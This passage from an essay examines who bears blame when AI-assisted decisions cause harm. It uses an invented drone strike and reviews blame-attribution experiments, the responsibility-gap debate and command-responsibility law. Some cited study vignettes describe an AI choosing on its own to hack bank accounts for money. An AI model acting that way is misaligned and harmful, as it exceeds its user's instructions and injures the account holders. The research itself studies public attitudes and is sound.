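The drone campaign illustrates this argument but does not prove it, because officials may have understood the scale and approved of it, which would be a moral failure but not a loss of skill. Hovd also accepts that institutions can preserve moral knowledge in rules and designs when individuals no longer have it, so automation need not always make them worse. Still, better footage would not solve the problem this argument describes. The approver sees one building at a time and the minister sees only a weekly total, so neither is well placed to ask what a dozen strikes every morning would do to the people who live there.

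## Whom do others blame when an AI-assisted decision does harm?

When the families of the nineteen dead learn that software ranked the warehouse as a target, they may blame the software or the approver who accepted its ranking. There are reasons to expect either. People might blame the machine and so see everyone who used it as less guilty, or they might blame the human closest to the harm, however little that person controlled.

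People seem to shift some blame to an AI even when it only gives warnings. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, had 388 people read about a driver who crashed a car fitted with an AI warning assistant, which was active in some versions of the story and inactive in others. On a 200-point scale, people rated the driver 28 points less responsible when the assistant was active, and the assistant 47 points more responsible. They still rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the assistant.

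In a follow-up with 194 people, the device was an ordinary tool without AI, and people did not rate it as more responsible when it was active. The driver's responsibility rating fell by 17 points, though this drop was not significant in the main analysis. Perhaps people hold a driver slightly less responsible when any warning device is active, but they held the device itself responsible only when it was an AI.

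### The pilots of Air France 447

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame the nearest operator, who only partly controlled the machine, and go on regarding the machine itself as faultless. The operator serves as a "moral crumple zone" that protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the Airbus's computers handed control to the pilots without the usual protection against stalling. One pilot pulled the nose up, which is the wrong response to a stall. Another tried to take over, but neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The nose eventually rose so far that the computer treated its readings as invalid and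 stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

The French investigators listed several causes, including the design of the aircraft's feedback and the crew's training, but American news outlets led with the pilots' mistakes. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft. Under certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a crash caused by a confusing handover also counts as the pilot's failure.

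The courts took much longer to decide. In 2023 a lower court cleared Air France and Airbus, finding some "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeals court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. It held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026), and fined each the maximum €225,000, less than €1,000 for each person killed. Both said they would appeal.

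So a moral crumple zone need not be permanent, although it took seventeen years to move the blame in this case. The appeals court may even have moved too much of it. Its wording assigns the pilots no blame, yet Elish thinks they should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall.

Elish gives the counterexample of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. People blamed the software and its manufacturer rather than the technicians, who could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain. The press reported the accidents almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the cause. Operators seem most likely to be blamed when the news breaks at once and they could see that something was wrong. The person who approved the warehouse strike would then be more likely to be blamed if the screen showed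 washing lines on the roof than if it showed only a rank, but would also deserve more of the blame.

### Sharing a mistake with an AI

Case studies cannot show how common this pattern is, because their authors choose which accidents to study. Experiments can keep the mistake the same and change only the partner. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online studies that did this with 1,801 people. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI system or a human colleague. An internal investigation found that the team had made a mistake but did not say which member had caused it. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 (all on the partner) to 100 (all on the employee). Some versions asked participants to imagine being the employee.

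| The team's mistake | Whom participants judged | Partner was an AI | Partner was a colleague | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying clients' finances | Someone else | 65 or 66 | 51 | 0.71 |
| Assigning wrong file numbers | Someone else | 65 | 54 | 0.60 |
| Discriminating between applicants | Someone else | 64 | 55 | 0.40 |
| Discriminating between applicants | Themselves | 56 | 45 | 0.46 |
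| Discriminating between applicants (an earlier study) | Themselves | 48 | 41 | 0.24 |
| Lending more than clients could repay | Themselves | 59 | 48 | 0.52 |

The paper gives two slightly different averages for the first case. The effect size *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so most of these effects are moderate. The employee's share rose in every comparison, and by about as much for a clerical error as for fraud.

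Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI as less autonomous, working within limits that others have set, and so look for the person who could have questioned or overruled it. In the studies of falsified finances and wrong file numbers, participants rated the human as much more autonomous than the AI, and these ratings statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which the employee's share rose. In a separate study, people also thought the AI had less of a mind, but that did not explain whom they held responsible.

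The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have called the human autonomous to justify their earlier answer. A better test would describe the AI as free to act in one version and tightly restricted in another.

Participants divided responsibility on a slider, so every point they withheld from the AI went to the employee. The results therefore show how people split the responsibility, but not whether they wanted to blame the employee more in absolute terms. When both partners were human, most answers to the falsification case were close to the middle, as expected with nothing to distinguish the two. When one partner was an AI, the answers were about twice as spread out, and some participants probably still put most of the responsibility on the AI.

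These results conflict less with the car experiment than they seem to, because the two studies made different comparisons. Longin and colleagues compared a driver who had an AI's help with a driver who had none, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one. People may blame someone less when an AI helped than when that person acted alone, but more than when a human colleague helped. No experiment here compared all three arrangements on the same task.

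### Who chose the harmful step

Unlike the bank stories, those in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) specified who had done what. Participants from Britain and the United States read about a user and an AI system that made money by hacking bank accounts. They rated the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could blame one without excusing the other.

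| Who decided | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and told the AI to hack | 87 | 47 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

Judgements of who had caused the losses followed the same pattern. People usually treat whoever acts last as the main cause, but when the user had ordered the hacking, participants named the user, who was further from the harm. People seem to blame whoever appears to have made the harmful choice. When a story doesn't say who that was, as in the bank studies, they may assume it was the human.

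People also blamed humans more than AIs for the same conduct. In another study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the order and the human did the hacking. A human who followed an AI's explicit order to hack received 87 points of blame, compared with 47 in the earlier study for an AI that followed the same order from a human. People are therefore likely to have less sympathy for an approver who says "the system recommended it" than for a system whose makers say "the user asked for it".

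In further studies, when the story included a developer who had skipped safety tests, participants blamed the user less, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. Another version described the AI as two components, one that planned and one that acted. When the AI had chosen the hacking, this description lowered the user's blame from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. An organisation could therefore change how much blame its staff receive just by describing its software in more detail.

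None of these stories matches the warehouse strike, in which the system proposed a specific harmful act and a person accepted it. The approver did not think of attacking the warehouse, which should count in their favour, but observers would know that the approver agreed to it. The results don't show which fact would affect blame more.

### Wanting someone to punish

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher (2016) suggests that people may want to punish someone and find nobody who deserves it. This could happen where there is a responsibility gap, meaning that neither the machine nor any programmer, user or owner can justly be blamed. Danaher argues that people are retributivists, who still want whoever caused the harm to suffer for it. This "retribution gap" could lead them to pick scapegoats or lose trust in the law.

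Philosophers dispute whether responsibility gaps exist, but the claim about what people want is easier to test. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested part of it with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In their story, a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. The pilot is an experienced human in one version and an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions" in the other. Participants rated the responsibility of the pilot and the general from 1 to 7.

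People thought the bombing was equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or an AI. They held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, with effect sizes of 0.62 in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. They held the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI, with effect sizes between 0.58 and 0.73. But the general who sent an AI received less blame than the human pilot did. The average for the general and the pilot together was about the same in both cases.

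This supports Danaher's view that people still look for someone to hold responsible when a machine does the killing. The participants did find someone to blame, namely the general, and many also blamed the AI, whose average rating was above the scale's midpoint in the United States and Germany. They did not seem to find blaming a machine absurd, though most philosophers regard it as a mistake. A retribution gap would then open later, when a court declined to convict anyone the public had already judged responsible.

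Kneer and Christen asked about responsibility, not punishment, and someone who calls an AI "responsible" may see no point in punishing it. A closer test would be to ask people what penalty they want and whether shutting down only the AI would satisfy them. The researchers also warn that people may get used to harm without punishment and stop demanding it even when a human is clearly at fault.

### Less responsible to themselves, more to others

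Cadets who received AI advice felt less responsible than cadets who decided alone, but observers in the bank studies held an employee more responsible when the employee worked with an AI than with a human colleague. The different comparisons explain part of this contrast. Participants in the bank studies who imagined being the employee also took more responsibility with an AI partner than with a human one.

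People judge themselves more gently than they judge others. In the discriminatory lending case, participants with an AI partner gave themselves 56 points and another employee 64. With a human partner the difference was slightly larger, at 45 against 55, so there is no sign that the AI widened it. The difference could be greater in real work, because the approver remembers having two minutes for each of eighty targets and a system that was usually right, while observers learn that nineteen people died and that the log shows the approver pressed "accept".

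Junior staff can still get most of the blame for a decision that hardly felt like theirs, and they may not get matching credit for successes. In the car experiment, people gave the active AI 86 points more responsibility when the driver avoided a crash than when the driver crashed. Nyilasy and colleagues warn that employees may suffer unfair blame and moral injury, and that organisations may learn the wrong lesson if the fault was in the model.

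The evidence about the senior people who chose the system is mixed. The general in the war-crime story was blamed more for sending an AI than for sending a human. But *Hiding Behind Machines* reports a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers escaped punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to people. People may hold a senior person responsible without being willing to punish them, and the laboratory harm was presumably far milder than a war crime.

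Neither experiment put an approver between the senior and the machine, but Carro and Lagnado found that adding another human, a developer, reduced the blame for the first. If the same holds for approvers, a minister who insists that a human accept every target also gains some protection from blame, whatever the minister's reasons. The comparison is imperfect because the developer had plainly done something wrong and an approver may not have. Blame would also depend heavily on how far back investigators looked. The log records the approver's name and the time of the decision, while the order to double the number of targets was given months earlier and didn't mention the warehouse.

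## When many people and a machine contribute, is anyone morally responsible?

Investigators could learn from the log who accepted the warehouse as a target, but not who deserves blame for the nineteen deaths. They might find so many contributors that they cannot tell which to blame. Or they might conclude that nobody is to blame, because no human had enough control over what the software recommended. Political theorists were writing about the first problem decades ago, usually in the context of government departments.

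### Many officials, one decision

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, examined this problem of many hands in the modern state, where officials contribute to decisions in many ways. He thought the two usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the whole organisation, both distort what responsibility means.

Blaming the person in charge can protect everyone involved, including that person. Thompson (2014) observes in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that leaders who publicly "take responsibility" typically suffer few consequences, and that the search for others who were responsible often ends there. The minister could apologise for the warehouse strike, stay in office, and spare the engineers any questions about old records.

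Blaming only the organisation treats all its members alike. An officer who protested against the two-minute limit would be as guilty, or as innocent, as the one who set it. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, does not object to fining or condemning organisations, whether or not they count as moral agents. But individuals still bear many of the consequences and have to carry out any reforms, so someone must work out what each of them did.

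Thompson holds individuals responsible for an outcome if their actions or omissions helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Applying this test mostly means deciding which excuses to accept.

Thompson counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other action sufficient to produce the result. An approver's decision to accept the warehouse can therefore be a cause even if another approver would have accepted it too, which may well be true, since organisations can easily replace people. Thompson uses this test because if being replaceable excused one approver, it would also excuse the replacement, and nobody would ever be responsible.

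Ignorance does not excuse people who avoided finding out or were negligent. Executives can be responsible for a mistake they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for example because their staff had strong incentives to work fast. This weakens the minister's defence of never having heard of the warehouse, because anyone who orders twice as many targets should expect some careless checks.

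People who say "I had no choice" usually mean that they did not choose their options. Thompson borrows Aristotle's example of a sea captain who must either throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship, but still decides which to do. Likewise, the approver could not extend the two minutes allowed for the decision, but could have rejected the target.

Thompson also recommends describing the harm precisely. Somebody in the story decided that a two-year-old record should count as much as a new one, even though nobody in it caused all the civilian deaths of the war. But Thompson accepts that everyone's faults, added together, may still seem too small for a disaster. That is a real difficulty, but it doesn't show that nobody is responsible. A driver who glances at a phone and kills a child is responsible for the death, even though the fault was small.

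### What computers add

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers were eroding accountability and identified four barriers to it (summarised in Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2022). The first is the problem of many hands, which computing makes worse by adding designers, engineers and programmers, often from several companies, to the officials who use the system. The second is the habit of treating bugs as unavoidable, which lets developers dismiss their errors. The third is that people can blame the computer as if it were a moral actor, and the fourth is that companies can own software without accepting liability for it.

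The warehouse story contains most of these. The company sold its ranking and left the decision to the customer, and an official could blame "the system" for the choice of target. But the software had no bug. It treated old records as its engineers intended, so even someone who thinks bugs are inevitable has no reason to excuse the engineers.

After the same accident, some people may blame the computer, as Nissenbaum worries, while others blame the operator and protect the machine, as in Elish's account of the moral crumple zone. The approver blames the ranking, the company blames the approver, and neither mentions the choice about old records. Nissenbaum's four barriers all help responsible people escape blame, but it takes a different argument to show that no one was responsible to begin with.

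### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), supplied that argument for machines that learn. With one addition about the machine itself, it runs as follows:

1. People are justly responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator by specifying how it will behave. The operator answers for what it does within the specification, and the maker answers for defects.
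3. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict or control what it does in a particular case.
4. Neither of them is therefore justly responsible for what it does in that case.
5. The machine cannot be responsible either.
6. So nobody is.

Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. Its makers might be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually fall, but they could not have predicted this particular wait. A system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias thinks that society will not give up such machines and so must deal with the responsibility gap in its morals and laws.

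In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied similar reasoning to war. Suppose an autonomous weapon deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers. Its programmers designed it to make its own decisions and could not predict this one. Its commander did not order the bombing, and officers do not ordinarily answer for everything a disobedient subordinate does. And no one can meaningfully punish the weapon.

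Sparrow then adds the moral premise that a war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise, an army treats its enemies "like vermin", and bereaved relatives cannot learn who was responsible or why. Accidents happen in any war, but Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to use a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible.

The warehouse is a poor example of such a gap, because the software did not learn on its own to rely on old records. Sparrow also accepts that human approval of each attack avoids the problem for a while, although the speed of battle will pressure armies to remove that approval. This assumes that approvers actually decide rather than accept whatever they are shown.

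The argument's weakest step is moving from "they could not predict this act" to "they are not responsible for it". Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, allowing that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without properly advertising their dangers. An army that uses a weapon knowing it will sometimes choose badly is in a similar position.

### Too many candidates, or none

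The problem of many hands and a responsibility gap can look the same from outside, because in both cases a terrible thing happens and nobody answers for it. But better evidence can help with many hands, because investigators can ask for the design records and find out who set the time limit and who ignored a complaint. In a true gap, they could know everything that everyone did and still find nobody to blame.

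The problem of many hands and the responsibility gap can each occur without the other. A committee that works entirely on paper can have the first problem, while a single engineer who designs, builds and launches an autonomous drone may face the second. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, keeps the two apart for this reason. The distinction also matters in practice, because a ministry that persuades the public that it faces a responsibility gap has a reason not to hold an inquiry.

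### Answering for a known risk

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that an autonomous weapon's independence excuses the people who use it. They compare such weapons with child soldiers. Children may not be fully responsible for the killings they commit, but nobody doubts that Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is responsible. The same reasoning applies when the purpose is less wicked. People who let a learner drive a car unsupervised are negligent, however unpredictable the learner is.

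These comparisons show that a weapon's partial independence is not an excuse in itself, but they don't show that everyone who uses such a weapon is to blame for what it does. Arming a child is always wrong, whereas a well-tested weapon might make fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

Simpson and Müller therefore turn to the "tolerance level", which is how reliable a system has to be, given its benefits, its costs and who bears the risk. If an engineer builds a bridge to a fair standard and it collapses in rain expected once in 300 years, nobody is to blame. The engineer is to blame if it collapses because they put too much sand in the concrete, and a driver is to blame if it collapses because they took a seven-ton lorry over its five-ton limit.

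If regulators allow a malaria drug to cause hallucinations in at most one patient in 1,000, a single case does not show whether the drug meets that limit. Simpson and Müller hold the company responsible for the harm because it knowingly sells a drug that can cause it, but they do not think the company is necessarily to blame. They accept that weapons can likewise cause harm for which no one is to blame.

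People can be responsible for accepting an error rate even if they cannot predict each error. A ministry that accepts that one in every hundred targets will be a civilian building has made a decision about the people in those buildings, even if it does not know their names. Matthias did not allow for this kind of responsibility when he dismissed statistics about lifts because they cannot guarantee that any one lift will work properly.

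It is hard to decide what a fair rate would be. Patients take a malaria drug for their own benefit, whereas the families in the warehouse bore the risk for the benefit of an enemy army. Simpson and Müller think that an army can sometimes impose such risks fairly, and they give governments the duty of regulating the weapons. Their answer depends on that regulation, because a ministry cannot defend a wrongful strike by saying that the system was within tolerance if nobody has set a limit or counts the errors.

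### Does a gap survive careful use?

Several philosophers deny that there are responsibility gaps. Königs lists Johannes Himmelreich and Daniel Tigard among them, and credits Himmelreich with the point that people who use autonomous systems negligently are to blame for the results. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that when such a machine causes harm, either no one is to blame or designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly at fault. They think the main question is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable.

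Königs accepts that responsibility gaps could exist, but challenges anyone who believes in them to say when they occur. An engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate its dangers is plainly to blame if it injures bystanders, even if the engineer could not have predicted exactly what it would do. The same is true of anyone who acts recklessly or wants the harm. Gaps can therefore arise only when everybody took proper care. Königs asks what conduct would be blameless with an autonomous machine but blameworthy with an ordinary one, and finds no clear answer.

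Himmelreich's definition of a gap, as Königs reports it, compares the machine's act with the same act by a person, which suggests why such cases still trouble people. A pilot who bombed the surrendering soldiers would have been responsible, but when a carefully tested weapon does it, perhaps nobody is. Königs replies that a human pilot might have had an excuse too, depending on the details. That is a fair objection to the definition, but Sparrow describes the bombing in enough detail to rule out most excuses. A careful army could then face what looks exactly like a war crime, with nobody guilty of it.

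Königs also argues that such gaps would matter little. People would still have good reason to be careful, since they would deserve blame and punishment for carelessness, and it might be fair to make them pay compensation even when they are blameless. This argument is convincing as long as somebody can prove who was careless. When the evidence is spread across a ministry and several companies, people may expect to escape blame whether or not they deserve it. Involving many people can therefore weaken the incentive to be careful even when there is no responsibility gap.

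Königs suggests that a government could show respect for the dead with monuments or a minute's silence, and that the best way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them. If an autonomous weapon would save lives, that seems to matter much more than what its use expresses. But relatives would not learn from a monument why their family died, and Sparrow thinks they are entitled to know.

Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that an unproblematic responsibility gap makes no sense, because calling something a gap implies that something is missing. The dispute is mostly about the word "gap". Königs had already said that if a gap is by definition a problem, the conclusion should be that there are no gaps.

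### More than one thing can be missing

Königs's argument is about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), argue that the responsibility gap is really a set of problems, because people can be responsible in several ways:

- **Culpability:** someone deserves blame for the harm.
- **Moral accountability:** the people involved can explain to others what they did and why.
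- **Public accountability:** officials can explain their decisions to the public and its institutions.
- **Active responsibility:** people know their duties to prevent harm, and are able and willing to carry them out.

Filling one of these gaps may leave the others open. A court could find an engineer culpable for the warehouse strike while the approver still could not tell the families why the building ranked fourth. Better training might make the next approver more careful without explaining this strike. Separating the gaps also answers part of Königs's case for not worrying about them, because a state that kills people and cannot explain why has failed them even if nobody deserves blame.

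It is less clear that all four should be called "responsibility gaps". An official who could explain a decision but refuses to is being secretive, and a lazy engineer is neglecting a duty. Calling these cases gaps risks making ordinary misconduct sound like a puzzle about machines.

### Deciding in advance who will answer

If nobody is clearly responsible afterwards, an institution might assign responsibility beforehand. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could write a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever autonomous weapons do. Relatives would then know who had accepted responsibility. But this could easily become the kind of ritual Thompson criticises, in which a leader accepts the blame and everyone else stops investigating. Volunteering also cannot make someone guilty of something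 they neither caused nor could have prevented.

Smith (2022), in *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, bases a more developed theory on John Rawls's political philosophy. In Rawls's theory, people cannot work out their fair share of a country's wealth through private dealings alone, so institutions set the rules. Smith thinks institutions should distribute responsibility for autonomous weapons similarly. One reason is that individuals would otherwise bear an unfair burden. For example, a commander cannot realistically intervene when a drone clearing a room mistakes someone for a fighter in a fraction of a second. Institutions also shape what soldiers can see and do by choosing their equipment, and only institutions can assure civilians that somebody will control the soldiers' power over them.

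Smith separates the consequences that people usually group together as "being held responsible". The manufacturer might have to compensate the victims, the commander might lose a promotion, and someone else might face criminal charges. To divide these consequences fairly, the people designing the rules should imagine that they do not know which position they will hold. If they might turn out to be a young lieutenant, an executive or a minister, they would reject rules that punish only lieutenants, as well as rules that put all the blame for a lieutenant's choices on executives or ministers.

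Smith's own experience shows why the rules should extend well beyond the battlefield. Defence consultants use combat simulations that help determine what weapons officers will have. The simulations Smith saw contained no civilians. An officer in the field cannot correct that omission, and investigators who began with the weapon's launch would probably miss it.

Assigning someone a duty does not by itself make them blameworthy, and it would be unjust to imprison them merely for holding the role. But an assignment can create a fault that would not otherwise exist. If the ministry had made one officer responsible for deleting old records and provided the staff to do it, that officer would clearly have failed in their duty by leaving the warehouse in the records.

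Thompson proposes something similar, called "prospective design responsibility". After a disaster, an organisation appoints overseers to find and correct faults in how it works, and blames them if they fail. The overseers need to be independent and well informed, so that they can't excuse a failure by pleading compulsion or ignorance. These requirements conflict to some extent, because overseers learn most from friendly insiders. Thompson also admits the irony that appointing overseers adds more people when the problem is that too many are already involved.

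### Two decisions on a tree

To study diffusion formally, Naumov and Tao represent a decision as a tree. At each branching point one agent chooses, and each path ends in an outcome. Here is the end of the warehouse decision, leaving out the earlier contributors:

```
Approver
 ├─ rejects ──> no attack
 └─ accepts ──> Commander
                 ├─ refuses ────> no attack
                 └─ authorises ─> attack
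```

Naumov and Tao define an agent as responsible if the agent could have guaranteed a different outcome. They work backwards from the outcomes to find out who could have. When the choice is the agent's own, the agent can guarantee a result if at least one branch leads to it for certain, but when the choice is someone else's, every branch must lead to it.

| What happens | Is the approver responsible? | Is the commander responsible? |
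|---|---|---|
| The approver accepts and the commander authorises: attack | Yes, could have rejected | Yes, could have refused |
| The approver accepts and the commander refuses: no attack | No, could not guarantee an attack | Yes, could have authorised |
| The approver rejects: no attack | No, could not guarantee an attack | No, never had the choice |

The attack is therefore a case of diffusion. But suppose the approver rejects the warehouse, and it really did hold drones, which later kill people in a nearby town. By this definition, neither person is responsible for the wrongful failure to attack, although the same pair of signatures would make both responsible for a wrongful attack.

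*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes a real arrangement with the same structure. In many American states, a death-row prisoner receives clemency only if both a board and the governor agree. If the board refuses, the prisoner dies, although neither the board nor the governor could have guaranteed a reprieve. Most people would still blame a board that refused to spare an innocent prisoner. Thompson's looser test of causation would allow this blame if the governor would have agreed or if both had refused. Some formal gaps may therefore come from strictly requiring that one person could have guaranteed a better result.

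Naumov and Tao prove that an arrangement can avoid diffusion only if one agent ends up with the whole choice on every path through the tree. They call such an arrangement an "elected dictatorship". With two people, the ministry could achieve this by making the approver's veto advisory, so that only the commander decides. With three people, an officer could send each target to one of two commanders, who would then decide alone. The officer would count as having no responsibility, even after deliberately choosing the more aggressive commander.

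The theorem is consistent with diffusion in some elected dictatorships. The United States Congress can pass a bill and override the president's veto, so in Naumov and Tao's simplified model it can secure either result. But if the president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure.

The order of decisions also affects who is responsible. In one of Jiang and Naumov's examples, a dance team must have a man and a woman in the same colour. Ann, Bob and Charles choose their costumes independently, and all choose different colours. None of them could have guaranteed a match, so nobody is responsible. If Ann chooses first and the men can see her choice, either man could match it, so both are responsible for a failure. If Ann chooses last, only she can always prevent a failure, so she alone is responsible for one. An organisation that wants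 a single responsible person might therefore have that person decide last and show them everything that has happened before.

Real organisations rarely meet the theorem's assumptions. It assumes that people act in turn, that everyone knows every earlier choice, and that results do not depend on chance, whereas a missile can miss. The theorem also excludes secret ballots, which can avoid diffusion without a dictator. But a secret majority vote among three people does this by leaving nobody responsible, because none of them can guarantee the result alone.

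Checking a large organisation would be hard even if it met the assumptions. Jiang and Naumov study arrangements in which each agent acts once, in a fixed order, and describe them with logical formulas. They prove that checking for diffusion is Π₂-complete and checking for gaps is Π₃-complete, so no known method can do either efficiently for every large arrangement.

Most importantly, the definition covers only whether an agent could have prevented an outcome, not whether the agent had any reason to. An approver who could not have known about the families is as responsible, in this sense, as one who saw them and did not care. An investigator can use the trees to work out whom to question, but not to assign blame.

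### Who is to blame for the warehouse?

Applied to the invented strike, these positions disagree less than their general claims suggest.

| Position | Verdict on the strike |
|---|---|
| Thompson | Several people are at fault, each for a particular decision |
| Matthias | The engineers can answer for their rule about old records, but not for anything the system taught itself in use |
| Sparrow | There is no gap if the approver and commander really made the decision |
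| Simpson and Müller | Those who put the system into use are responsible, though perhaps not to blame if it met a fair limit on errors |
| Königs, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp | There is no gap, because someone was careless |
| Santoni de Sio and Mecacci | Some people are to blame, but perhaps none of them can explain the ranking to the families |
| Smith | The consequences should reach the company and the minister as well as the officers |
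| Naumov and Tao | The approver and commander both had the power to stop the attack |

The engineers and whoever set the two-minute limit seem most at fault. Buildings change use in wartime, so the engineers should have expected old records to cause errors. Whoever set the limit should have known that approvers could not check much in two minutes. The commander shares the blame for authorising twelve attacks based on such checks. The minister is at fault for asking for more targets without also asking for more staff.

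The approver is to blame if the screen showed washing lines. If it showed only a rank and an address, the approver may still be at fault for never objecting to such a poor check. The analyst probably deserves the least blame, because he or she recorded the building correctly and then had thousands of other entries to maintain.

A few changes to the story could produce a real gap in responsibility. Suppose staff had rechecked every record that week, the approver had spent an hour on the evidence, and the company had tested the system thoroughly against a strict limit on errors. Suppose too that the families had moved in the night before, and the system mistook their arrival for a delivery of parts because of a pattern nobody had reason to suspect. Then there might be nobody to blame. The state would still owe the survivors compensation and an explanation, and it would have to decide whether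 to keep using the system now that it knew about the pattern.

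## Can a commander be convicted when AI helped choose the target?

The commander in the invented strike authorised twelve attacks based on two-minute checks. That may justify moral blame, but a criminal court can convict only if a prosecutor proves every element of a defined crime, including what the accused knew or intended. When Bo (2025) examined the question in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime involving AI-enabled targeting, so lawyers have to argue from older cases about soldiers.

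A prosecutor could charge the commander directly for the attack. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a prosecutor can also charge a superior for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes.

### From Yamashita to the Rome Statute

In 1945 an American military commission sentenced General Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for atrocities by Japanese troops in the Philippines. The prosecution did not prove that Yamashita had ordered the atrocities, and he said that American attacks had cut his communications with his troops. The US Supreme Court declined to intervene in 1946. Lawyers still disagree about whether the commission convicted him because he must have known of the killings or simply because he was in command.

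Later treaties specify what a superior must have known. Under Article 86 of Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions, superiors are responsible if they knew about a subordinate's breach, or should have recognised it from the information they had, and did not take all feasible measures against it. The ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act* explains that Article 87 requires commanders to prevent, suppress and report grave breaches. Article 28 of the International Criminal Court's *Rome Statute* has separate tests for military and civilian superiors.

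| Rule | Whom it covers | What they must have known about the crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 86 | Superiors in general | They knew, or had information that should have led them to the conclusion |
| Rome Statute, Article 28(a) | Military commanders and people effectively acting as such | They knew, or should have known in the circumstances |
| Rome Statute, Article 28(b) | Other superiors, such as most ministers | They knew, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes |

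The tests differ most for a superior who never received any reports. A military commander can be guilty under the Rome Statute for not asking, but a minister who simply heard nothing is safe. To convict a military commander, the prosecutor must prove that:

1. Forces committed a crime within the Court's jurisdiction.
2. The commander had effective control over those forces.
3. The commander knew or should have known that they were committing the crime or were about to.
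4. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to refer it to the competent authorities.
5. The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did not require the last element, according to the Case Matrix Network. The tribunal also held that commanders who knew a crime was coming could not make up for failing to prevent it by punishing the culprits afterwards.

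### What Bemba did, and why it was enough

Jean-Pierre Bemba led a Congolese armed movement that sent soldiers into the Central African Republic in 2002. The soldiers killed, raped and looted, and in 2016 the International Criminal Court convicted Bemba as their commander. In June 2018 the court's appeals judges acquitted him by three to two (International Criminal Court, 2018). They first excluded many crimes that fell outside the charges, leaving one murder, the rapes of 20 people and five acts of pillage. For these remaining crimes, the acquittal depended on whether Bemba had taken "all necessary and reasonable measures".

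Bemba had taken some steps. An inquiry he set up led to the trial of seven soldiers, though only for stealing minor items and small sums. He also gave a speech to his troops, wrote to a United Nations representative and sent out further investigators. The trial judges found all this inadequate and listed other steps he could have taken, such as training the troops properly and moving them away from civilians.

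The appeals majority objected to judging a commander against a list drawn up in hindsight. Commanders need not take every possible measure, and may choose the one that disrupts their operations least, as long as it can reasonably be expected to work. Trial judges must identify concrete steps that a diligent commander in the same position would have taken. The majority also thought the trial judges had underestimated how hard it was for Bemba to investigate crimes in a foreign country, and had given too much weight to his wish to protect his movement's reputation.

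To convict a commander over a poor inquiry, the prosecutor must show that its failings were serious, and that the commander knew about them and had the practical ability and authority to correct them.

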